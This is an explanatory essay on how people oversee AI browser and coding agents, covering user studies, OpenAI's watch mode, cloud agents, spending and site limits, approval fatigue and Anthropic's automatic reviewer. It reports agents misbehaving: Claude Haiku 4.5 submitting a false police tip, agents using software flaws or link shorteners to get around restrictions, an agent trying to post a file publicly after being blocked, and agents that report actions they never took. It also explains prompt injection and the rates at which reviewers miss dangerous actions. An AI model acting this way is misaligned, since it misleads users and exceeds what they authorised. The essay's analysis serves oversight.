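People who use agents every day seem to have largely stopped watching them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They supervised coding agents by setting limits in advance, agreeing on a plan, monitoring the work and reviewing the result. But the developers rarely monitored, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked.

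The researchers think this is partly because the developers divided their work into small tasks, which an agent could finish quickly. The developers might have watched longer runs more closely. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced with agents, so less experienced users may behave differently.

Monitoring didn't seem to help them much anyway. One developer estimated that an agent wrongly explained its own actions 10% of the time, and sounded confident when it did. Another found that once an agent had started making mistakes, correcting it usually didn't help, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. In that case, catching an error early saves only the time the agent would have spent finishing the failed run.

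Some developers relied on easier-to-check signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long. The *Magentic-UI* paper offers some support for this, reporting that on one set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and unsuccessful ones 237. A user could check only the runs that went well past their usual length. That would take almost no attention, but it would miss the failures that finish quickly, and half of the unsuccessful runs ended in under four minutes.

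People also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another, who often built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasoning from 12 regular AI users, who checked high-priority work more carefully than low-priority work.

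Time pressure and confidence in the AI also mattered. One interviewee accepted lower quality when in a rush. Another examined the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

It is often sensible to adjust the amount of checking to suit a deadline or a run of earlier successes, but users can't tell from either whether the current result is right. Some interviewees had deliberately reduced their checking, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One started checking again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

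People may check an agent's work less when the task is unfamiliar, which is when they are most likely to need help. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study trusted the agent when it used a programming library or language they didn't know. A traveller who has never applied for a visa may similarly accept whatever the agent enters on the form.

### Checking without finding the mistake

Even people who try to check an agent's work can miss a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the built-in checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

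Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Lack of activity wasn't the main reason. The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases:

- In 65, they did at least some checking beyond what the task required.
- In 40, they checked something relevant to the task's requirements.
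- In 35, their check produced evidence of the mistake.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the mistake. (They fixed two more by other routes.)

The largest losses occurred early because many checks couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the balance wouldn't be zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" often amounted to rerunning the supplied example.

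A shopper can make the same error by counting the items in the cart. If the list and the cart both have 23 items, the matching count is reassuring, but the milk could still be the wrong size. Someone watching the run could see the agent add all 23 items without comparing any sizes with the list.

People also notice mistakes and let them pass. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, one participant saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own site. The participant said this defeated the point, but then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another asked for six recipes, received five and decided that was good enough. Accepting five recipes may have been reasonable, but trusting the agent on the aquarium left the user with a price that could be wrong.

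In the programming experiment, participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time on the tasks they fixed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Clicks and messages are therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone is supervising an agent.

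Knowledge of the subject helped more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who didn't. Knowing the airline's baggage rules may help someone booking a flight more than knowing the agent well.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had caught a mistake, but they had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen who fixed one hidden mistake and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough, on average, on the task where they had succeeded. After watching a run, it may be more useful to ask what you compared than whether the result looks right.

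Participants easily spotted faulty code when the built-in checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. A browser user gets similar help from an error message or an agent that is visibly stuck. But websites can also wrongly indicate success, as with the "Saved" message in Yin and colleagues' tests. Someone who watches the whole run sees the same message as the agent and may be misled too.

A visible failure also made people more careful on the next task, though apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the drop may be exaggerated. Still, a shopper who has just found unwanted eggs in the cart will probably check the next order closely, but may stop doing so after one good order.

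## Choosing where the agent runs: on screen, in the background or in the cloud

Where a browser agent runs partly determines how much of its work a person can watch. It may run in the user's current tab, in another tab of the same browser, or in a browser on a remote computer. In early 2025, OpenAI's agent paused on email sites when the user left. By the end of 2026, the company was offering agents that keep working after the user closes the laptop.

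### Three places to run the same task

Suppose the grocery shopper is already signed in to the supermarket's website. If the agent works in the visible tab, the shopper can watch each product go into the cart and stop the agent as soon as something looks wrong. But they can't use that tab for anything else, and some agents work only while their tab is in front.

If the agent works in a background tab, as Gemini in Chrome can, the shopper can read the news while it fills the cart. The computer has to stay on with the browser open, and the shopper has to remember to check on the agent, because no alert appears if it adds the wrong taco shells.

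In both cases the agent can usually use any account that is open in the browser. This saves the shopper from signing in again, but an agent that needs only the supermarket account may also be able to get into their email.

A cloud agent runs on a remote computer with its own browser. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins on the user's device. The shopper has to sign in to the supermarket's website again, but can then close the laptop while the agent continues.

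| | Visible tab | Background tab | Remote computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user have to be there? | Yes, at the screen | No, but the computer has to stay on | Only to sign in, answer questions or approve actions |
| Which accounts can the agent use? | Usually any that are open in the user's browser | Usually any that are open in the user's browser | Those the user has signed in to on the remote browser |
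| How does the user notice trouble? | By watching the page | By switching to the tab | By opening the app or getting a notification |
| How does the user stop the run? | With the stop button in front of them | By going back to the tab or closing the browser | Through the app, since closing the laptop has no effect |

A visible agent is the easiest to supervise, but it can often reach the most accounts. A cloud agent starts without access to any, but it can gain access over time. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a login stays active for later tasks until it expires, even if the user stops the run. Notebookcheck points out that the user can't log out from the website and has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

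Closing the laptop is a crude way to stop an agent running on the user's own computer in an emergency. To stop a cloud agent, the user has to get back to the app, and the app has to respond. The reviewer at MacStories couldn't get the cloud browser's logins to work in Safari on a Mac but had better results on an iPhone.

Where the browser runs and whose logins it uses are separate choices. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, Claude can work in its own browser in a side panel, without touching the user's tabs or logins, or in the user's Chrome with their signed-in accounts. Anthropic recommends the side panel for people who want to hand over the web part of a task and keep working, and Chrome for work on a page in front of them. In the side panel, a grocery agent would start without the shopper's order history, so it couldn't choose the brands they had bought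 before.

### How watch mode worked

In December 2024 Google presented Project Mariner, a research prototype that could click, scroll and type only in Chrome's active tab. Google said it chose this limit so that users would know what the agent was doing, but the limit also kept them from doing anything else in the browser. In May 2025 Google moved Mariner to virtual machines in its cloud, where it could work on up to ten tasks at once while the user did something else.

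OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a remote browser from the start. OpenAI suggested that users could have it order a mug in one conversation while it booked a campsite in another. The technology didn't require users to watch, but OpenAI added a rule, called watch mode, that required it only on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services.

Watch mode automatically paused the run if the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. OpenAI's example shows a Gmail warning that the site handles sensitive data, with a suggestion to enlarge the view of the agent's browser. The user could then choose "Monitor task" to continue the run or "Keep paused".

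OpenAI's safety report gave no time limit for inactivity. Whatever the limit was, watch mode could detect only whether someone was there. A user could presumably keep the page open and move the mouse now and then without paying attention, while another might seem inactive because they were reading a draft email carefully.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about email. When it gave Operator's model 100 typical tasks without any safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe. The model sent an email to the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service. Three of those five mistakes happened in email, where watch mode would have required someone to be present.

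OpenAI attributed most of the later reduction in risk to confirmations. But Operator asked for confirmation in only 92% of the cases where it should have, and a person watching could have caught some of the others. OpenAI didn't report how often that happened.

### Watch mode in ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI (2025) kept watch mode when it gave Operator a newer model that May and when Operator became part of ChatGPT agent in July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account. It then stayed on for the rest of the run, and the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

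The longer rule makes some sense as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the agent. An agent might read a malicious email and act on it several sites later. A user who stopped watching once the agent left the inbox would miss the action.

It could also use up the time saved by delegating. Suppose that five minutes into a 20-minute run, the grocery agent opens the shopper's email and spends two minutes looking for last week's order. Instructing, reviewing and average repair take 8 minutes, as before. If the shopper had to watch only the email part, the total would be 10 minutes, compared with 15 for shopping by hand. Under ChatGPT agent's rule, they would have to watch the remaining 15 minutes of the run, for a total of 23 minutes. It would then be quicker for the shopper to find the old order and paste it into the instruction.

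OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against people who ask for harmful tasks. It's hard to see how having to watch would stop people from doing what they intended, although it would make it difficult for one person to run many such tasks at once.

Users could leave the agent to work unless it was on a sensitive page, such as a bank's, where leaving stopped the run. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised a notification on the user's phone when the task was done. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent could sometimes continue if it asked for feedback and the user didn't reply.

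In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. This brought the agent onto the user's own computer, where it could use sites they were already signed in to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. People who didn't want the agent to use their accounts could run it in a logged-out mode.

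Google and Anthropic rely more on advice. Google urges users to monitor Gemini in Chrome but doesn't make them stay on its tab. Anthropic recommends using Claude in Chrome on the page in front of the user but doesn't make the user stay there either. Such advice doesn't inconvenience the user when a run is harmless, but it won't stop the agent when the user forgets to come back.

### The cloud browser takes over

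When Ars Technica tested Atlas's agent in 2025, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, a more basic problem for anyone hoping to delegate a long one. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which it said could "stay with a project for hours if needed", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

At first, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser suggested tasks on public websites, such as finding an item in stock or requesting quotes through a public form. On August 25, OpenAI added support for websites that require a login. OpenAI told users in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that they could now "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". The user can close the computer and turn off the phone while the agent works, but the agent pauses if it needs information, a login or a confirmation.

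Signing in was one of the steps that required the user's involvement, and it now requires less. In Operator, the user took control of the agent's browser and typed the password there, while OpenAI stopped taking screenshots. With the cloud browser, a second AI model checks the page for signs of phishing, and then the user fills in a secure form. The user can still inspect the live website before typing anything.

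Keeping the agent signed in also lets users schedule work. go9x's *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* gives the example of downloading an invoice every month, which would otherwise require someone to type the password each time. ChatGPT agent could already repeat tasks daily, weekly or monthly in 2025. On the day it added logins to the cloud browser, OpenAI also let ChatGPT Work start a task automatically when a new Gmail message arrived, through a connection to Gmail. Operator, by contrast, would have paused in Gmail as soon as its user looked at something else.

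A run that starts by itself is harder to supervise than one the user starts and then leaves unattended. Someone who has just sent an agent to fill a cart knows there is a cart to check. If an incoming email starts the agent, the user may not know it is running until it asks for something or finishes.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI went further on September 29 with Dots, which it calls "always-on agents". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, works across the apps its user connects to it, and takes on continuing responsibilities within limits the user sets. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff.

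OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who might ask a dot to watch their internet bill. The dot would notice a price increase and look for a better deal, even with the app closed. In another example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request.

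The attention-time formula still applies to work like this, but the comparison changes. Most people don't check their old purchases for price drops every day, so a dot that does this doesn't save them time. It may save them money while adding a few minutes of reading and approving. A dot that raises many minor matters could take up more attention than it saves, even if nobody watches it work.

OpenAI's dots still need the user to approve purchases and the use of a saved login, so Dent (2026) slightly overstates their independence in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* by describing them as working "without any supervision or assistance". According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user checks the address and approves the login once. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. This takes much less time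 than taking over Operator's browser to type a password, but the user also sees less of what the agent is about to enter.

Dots were initially available mainly to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Altman had said Dots needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and users learn how people used them. OpenAI later said more efficient models had made the expansion possible, so its stated reasons had little to do with supervision.

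The same update introduced an activity view, in which users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work. It is more like a list of current jobs than a live view of a single browser. It should help users find a run they had forgotten about or didn't know had started, but it may not help them spot the wrong product in a cart, because they would still have to open the task and compare the details.

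Competition probably encouraged companies to let agents work alone, because an assistant that stopped whenever its user looked away would be hard to sell beside always-on ones. Meta launched an always-on assistant, Muse, on September 8, and Anthropic followed with a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Counting OpenAI, three companies had released always-on assistants within about six weeks.

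### What became of watch mode

Watch mode seems to have disappeared along with the products that used it. OpenAI closed Operator's website after moving its features into ChatGPT agent. It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser don't mention watch mode. According to the same instructions, a run can continue after the user leaves the conversation, whereas ChatGPT agent paused if the user left in a sensitive context.

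The old descriptions can still mislead people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page opens with a notice that the product is no longer available, but its safety section still lists watch mode as a safeguard. Someone who reads only that section might think ChatGPT will stop if they leave it unattended in their email.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced or explained the end of watch mode. In July 2025 it said it might revisit the rule, depending on its other safeguards and what it learned from people's use of the agent. It also planned to keep adjusting how much oversight it required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. These statements suggest that OpenAI always saw compulsory watching as temporary, but they don't show that agents had become safe enough to use email unwatched.

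The cloud browser keeps most of the other controls. It still has confirmations, and users can still take over, follow a run's progress or stop it. They can also control which websites the agent may open. The main control OpenAI dropped was the automatic pause when the user was away.

That may be less of a loss than it sounds, because people often overlook mistakes while they watch. The confirmations that remain also accounted for most of the protection in OpenAI's early tests. But a confirmation helps only if the agent asks for it. If the agent fails to detect that it is about to send something private, a user who has left will find out afterwards, if at all. Users who want the old protection now have to stay and watch whenever the agent is in their inbox.

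### How approval habits change with experience

Many users would probably stop watching the agent even if it ran on screen. The best evidence comes from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions.

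Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.) The agent didn't necessarily do worse for them, because someone who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt to stop a mistake, while someone who approves each action can refuse it. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when necessary.

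The figures don't show that individual users became more trusting. People who found Claude Code unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more satisfied users in the experienced group. Others may have taken a while to change a default setting that had annoyed them from the start. Even among the most experienced users, fewer than half of sessions used full automatic approval.

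Browser agents may also call for different habits. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and automatic tests may reveal a mistake within minutes, but a user can't take back an email once it has reached the wrong person. Users also have to notice when they need to step in, which is fairly easy when the agent is in the next window but much harder when it is using a website on a remote computer while they are at lunch.

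### Choosing a place for each task

The cloud is usually the best place to run tasks that only involve reading. A wrong answer may waste the user's time, but the agent won't have changed anything, and the user can check the important facts on the original pages. If the task involves a private account, the cloud browser has the advantage of being signed in only to the accounts the user has given it. That advantage shrinks as logins accumulate, so it makes sense to clear those that no future task will need.

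OpenAI warns that a site may block its cloud browser even when the site works normally on the user's own computer. The shopper may then have to run the agent in a background tab and leave the laptop open.

For reversible changes, either place works if the user reviews the result before it matters. The number of changes also matters. Removing a label from one email is easy to undo, but OpenAI counted removing labels in bulk among the more serious mistakes in its test. A user who wants an agent to reorganise an inbox could have it do ten messages first, check those, and then let it do the rest unwatched.

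Payments and messages are easier to manage in two parts. The agent can do the slow work unattended, such as comparing flights or drafting a reply, and stop before the final click. The user needs to be present for only a minute or so and knows when to look. If the run takes 20 minutes and the checkout takes one minute of attention, the grocery shopper would spend 9 minutes on the order, compared with 28 when watching the whole run.

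| Task | Where to run it | When the user should look |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages, such as comparing flights | Remote computer | Afterwards, to check important facts on the original pages |
| Reading a private account, such as comparing utility plans | Remote computer, signed in only to the accounts it needs | When signing in, and afterwards to check the result and clear the login if no later task needs it |
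| A few reversible changes, such as filling a cart | Remote computer, or a background tab if the site blocks it | Once, before anything becomes final |
| Many changes at once, such as sorting an inbox | Visible tab for a small first batch, then a background tab or remote computer | During the first batch and again at the end |
| Payments and bookings | Remote computer or background tab to prepare, visible page to pay | At the checkout, to compare the item, date and total with what they wanted |
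| Emails and other messages | Remote computer or background tab to draft, visible page to send | Before sending, to read the text and check the recipient and attachments |

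## Setting limits before leaving an agent alone

Before leaving an agent alone, a user can tell it not to buy anything or give it an account with no saved payment card. The instruction works only if the agent follows it, while an agent without a card has nothing to pay with even if it ignores or misreads the instruction. An unattended run usually needs both kinds of limit, and the choice of limits depends on what is likely to go wrong.

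### What goes wrong when people delegate

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drew up a list of failure types from 120 posts, had an AI model look for missing types in larger samples, and checked its suggestions themselves. The final list has 23 types in seven groups, and the model used it to find 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

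The study excluded cases in which an agent simply couldn't do the job, because its subject was how agents behaved with work people had entrusted to them.

| Group of failures | Share of reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress, stopping before the task is done |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction, departing from an approved plan |
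| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
| Misjudged authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task, taking a serious action without asking |
| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% | Sounding too certain, agreeing against the evidence |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Showing one customer's details to another |
| Apparent success that misses the aim | 1.9% | Marking a support request as resolved before the customer agrees |

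These shares don't show how often a grocery agent will fail, because most of the posts came from programming communities and people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, although about 95% of the failures it reported were correct.

The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users to find out how common the failures were. Each person read short scenarios about five of the failure types and reported whether they had experienced them. Eleven of the 17 people asked about agents running on without progress had seen it happen. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose information.

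The participants rated those last two types as the most serious. Across all 23, the more serious they considered a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice. These are opinions, and people who hadn't experienced a failure tended to rate it as more serious. Still, a user who sets limits only after noticing a problem may guard mainly against the milder failures.

People who had experienced a failure most often responded in the long term by changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the changes they described. People who only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Rewriting an instruction is quicker than changing permissions, but agents ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common type of failure in the Reddit posts, at 13% of reports.

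### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several cases in which written limits failed on real websites. The cases come from the company's tests and its own use of Claude, not from errands for consumers. Anthropic sorted them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
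- Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

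Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). So the model had to judge whether a false tip counted as destructive.

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. But according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic didn't find it in its test logs until September 28, ten weeks later. On October 7, the company told the police, who hadn't known about the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

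A more careful list of prohibitions might have mentioned forms, but it could have missed something else. A program that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip without relying on the model's judgment. Afterwards, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off internet access is easy to enforce, but it won't work for someone who wants an agent to buy groceries online.

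Random pages are also a much harder test than a single supermarket site, and an agent with a shopping list has less reason to invent an eyewitness account. Another case in the report, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), is closer to an ordinary errand. A model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. A shopper who writes "stop before paying" relies on the same kind of instruction.

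Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and said it was changing Claude's training to make this behaviour less likely.

### Writing down the scope and when to stop

The quickest way to set limits is to write them into the instruction. For the grocery order, the shopper might write: "Use only the supermarket's website. Add only the items on this list, in the quantities shown. If something is out of stock, skip it and tell me. Don't send messages, fill in other forms or change my account. Stop when the cart is complete, after three failed attempts to add the same item, or after 30 minutes."

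The first three sentences describe what the agent may do, so the shopper doesn't have to think of every form or special offer on the site. The prohibitions cover the mistakes that seem most likely. Without the sentence about stock, an agent that can't find the taco shells might reasonably choose a substitute or message customer service.

The stopping conditions deal with runs that continue without progress, the failure people reported most often. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study sets explicit limits on time and attempts, and tells the agent to get approval before expanding a task. A browser agent may not track time well, so it's safer to set a phone timer too.

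Writing all this might take two minutes the first time, but the shopper can save the text and paste it in every week. The agent may still misread or ignore it. Complaints about agents not following instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the failures on Reddit over the 18 months, perhaps because models improved or because people complained more about other things.

### Choosing which sites the agent may use

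A user can also have the software limit where the agent goes. In Claude's current browser side panel, when the agent asks to act on a site, the user can allow all actions there, allow that action once, or refuse. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes an older side panel, in which the agent first presents a plan listing the sites it wants to use and needs permission to use any others. On company plans, an administrator can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites.

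If only the supermarket's site is on the list, the agent can't follow an advertisement to a fake shop or open the shopper's email. Approving a site takes a few seconds, but the delays add up when a task involves many sites, such as comparing hotels, because the agent may stop at each new one. Some supermarkets also use a different web address for signing in or paying, so even this order may need a second approval.

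Within an approved site, the agent can still choose the wrong product, accept a subscription or change the delivery address. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* recommends starting with trusted sites and avoiding content posted by unknown people. But an agent on a trusted supermarket site may still read customer reviews written by strangers, so trusting the site doesn't guarantee that everything on the page is safe.

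### Limiting accounts and hiding passwords

An agent is safest logged out when its task doesn't need an account. For example, if it is checking which branch stocks a product, staying logged out prevents it from using the user's address, saved card or loyalty points.

The grocery order is harder because the agent needs the shopper's order history to choose familiar brands. A new supermarket account would protect the old one but have no history. A separate browser profile is a better compromise. Browsers such as Chrome keep each profile's logins separate, so the shopper can sign in to only the supermarket on the agent's profile.

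Setting up the profile might take four minutes, and the shopper can reuse it for every later order. It keeps the agent out of email and bank accounts, but the agent can still access everything in the supermarket account. The shopper can also delete the saved payment card, but would then have to enter it at checkout.

A browser agent can sign in to a site without the AI model knowing the password. *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how Claude can use a person's passwords, with permission, without seeing them. OpenAI's cloud browser similarly has the user fill in a secure form. A model that has never seen a password can't repeat it in a report or type it into the wrong page.

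Hiding the password from the agent protects only the password. Once signed in, it can still do anything the account and the agent's other limits allow. If the shopper uses the same password for their bank, hiding it protects the bank account much more than the supermarket account.

### Capping what it can spend

A spending limit in the instructions, such as "spend no more than $120", depends on the agent adding up the cart correctly and obeying the limit. If the agent uses a prepaid card, or a card number with its own spending limit, the payment company enforces the limit. Setting up such a card may take a few minutes, depending on the bank.

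A spending cap prevents a single very expensive mistake but does little to stop cheap ones, such as four cartons of unwanted eggs, which would fit within almost any weekly grocery budget. A card that allows $120 per purchase may also permit five purchases in a row, so it's worth limiting the weekly total too.

A spending cap set just above the expected bill may be too low, because the final price can change when the supermarket weighs fruit or replaces an item. If the cap blocks the payment, the shopper may have to spend several minutes fixing the order. A margin of about $20 would save time, though it would also let the agent waste up to $20 more.

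### Deciding what always needs approval

Some actions are serious enough that the user may want to approve them every time, even on a trusted site. Claude in Chrome always asks for permission before changing permission settings, granting an authorisation or entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic prohibits it from doing certain things even with permission, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files.

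These rules could stop many costly mistakes, but they have gaps too. A false police tip isn't a purchase, a new account or a deletion, and the agent might not recognise it as sensitive information. What happens next depends on which of three modes the user has chosen:

- In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action.
- In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action, and Claude asks only when needed.
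- In the mode that skips approvals, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Manual mode may be the safest for someone who reads every request, but it stops the run at every step. If a grocery order takes 30 steps and each approval takes five seconds, the approvals take only two and a half minutes, but the shopper can't leave for the 20 minutes the agent is working. Like any watched run, this takes longer than shopping by hand.

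### Why people stop reading the prompts

People who see many approval requests tend to stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best data comes from the programming agent Claude Code, whose users accept 97% of requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the actions are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a practice environment, where the agent asked for approval as usual. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals.

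Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. People refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no real files to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. A dangerous command can also be harder to recognise than a large grocery bill. Even so, going by these figures, a shopper who approved every step of two 30-step orders in one sitting would be much less attentive by the end.

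Fewer requests would help with the decline in how many dangerous commands people catch over a session, but people missed about five in six even near the start. The content of the requests is probably just as important as their number. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Plans may need changing more often, but people can also compare a plan with what they want.

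A useful approval request for a supermarket order might read "Place order: 23 items, $94.60, pick-up on Saturday at 10". A shopper who expected to pay $75 or collect the food on Friday could spot the problem right away. "Allow Claude to click?" gives them nothing to check. Anthropic's experiment didn't compare differently worded requests, so it can't show how much better the detailed one would work.

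Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that doesn't require approvals or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. A shopper tired of approving every grocery item might also turn off the requests, including the one that would have let them stop a wrong payment.

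People don't seem to object to an agent asking permission as such. Mittal and colleagues' collection included 276 complaints about agents taking a serious action without asking and 81 about agents asking unnecessarily. The people surveyed also rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures. Choosing when to interrupt is a separate problem, but payment is an obvious moment for the grocery order.

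### Automatic reviewers

If people read requests badly, an automatic reviewer can check them instead. This is a second model or program that inspects an agent's actions and can block or pause them. Unlike watch mode, it works without the user present.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Some actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, don't need review. For most other actions outside the user's project, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages and files the agent has read.

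Anthropic left these out on purpose because an agent might give a convincing but wrong reason for an action, and a web page might contain a prompt injection. A separate scanner checks what the agent reads for prompt injections and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

The review has two stages. A quick check flags any action that might be dangerous, erring on the side of blocking. The model then reviews flagged actions again, reasoning about each before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to go back to the user.

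An incident at Anthropic resembles the persistence described in its October report. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the file on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Reviewers make two sorts of mistake. They can block a harmless action (a false alarm) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). Anthropic has published rates for both:

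| What the reviewer examined | Type of mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work | False alarm | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Miss | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | Miss | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Miss | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Miss | 7% |

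The first three results come from an earlier version, so the rates aren't all directly comparable. The 17% represents only about nine actions, but these were mistakes an agent had made in real work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

A clearly written scope may therefore help the reviewer as well as the agent. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A shopper with two deliveries who writes "cancel my delivery" risks the same mistake, and can prevent it by giving the date.

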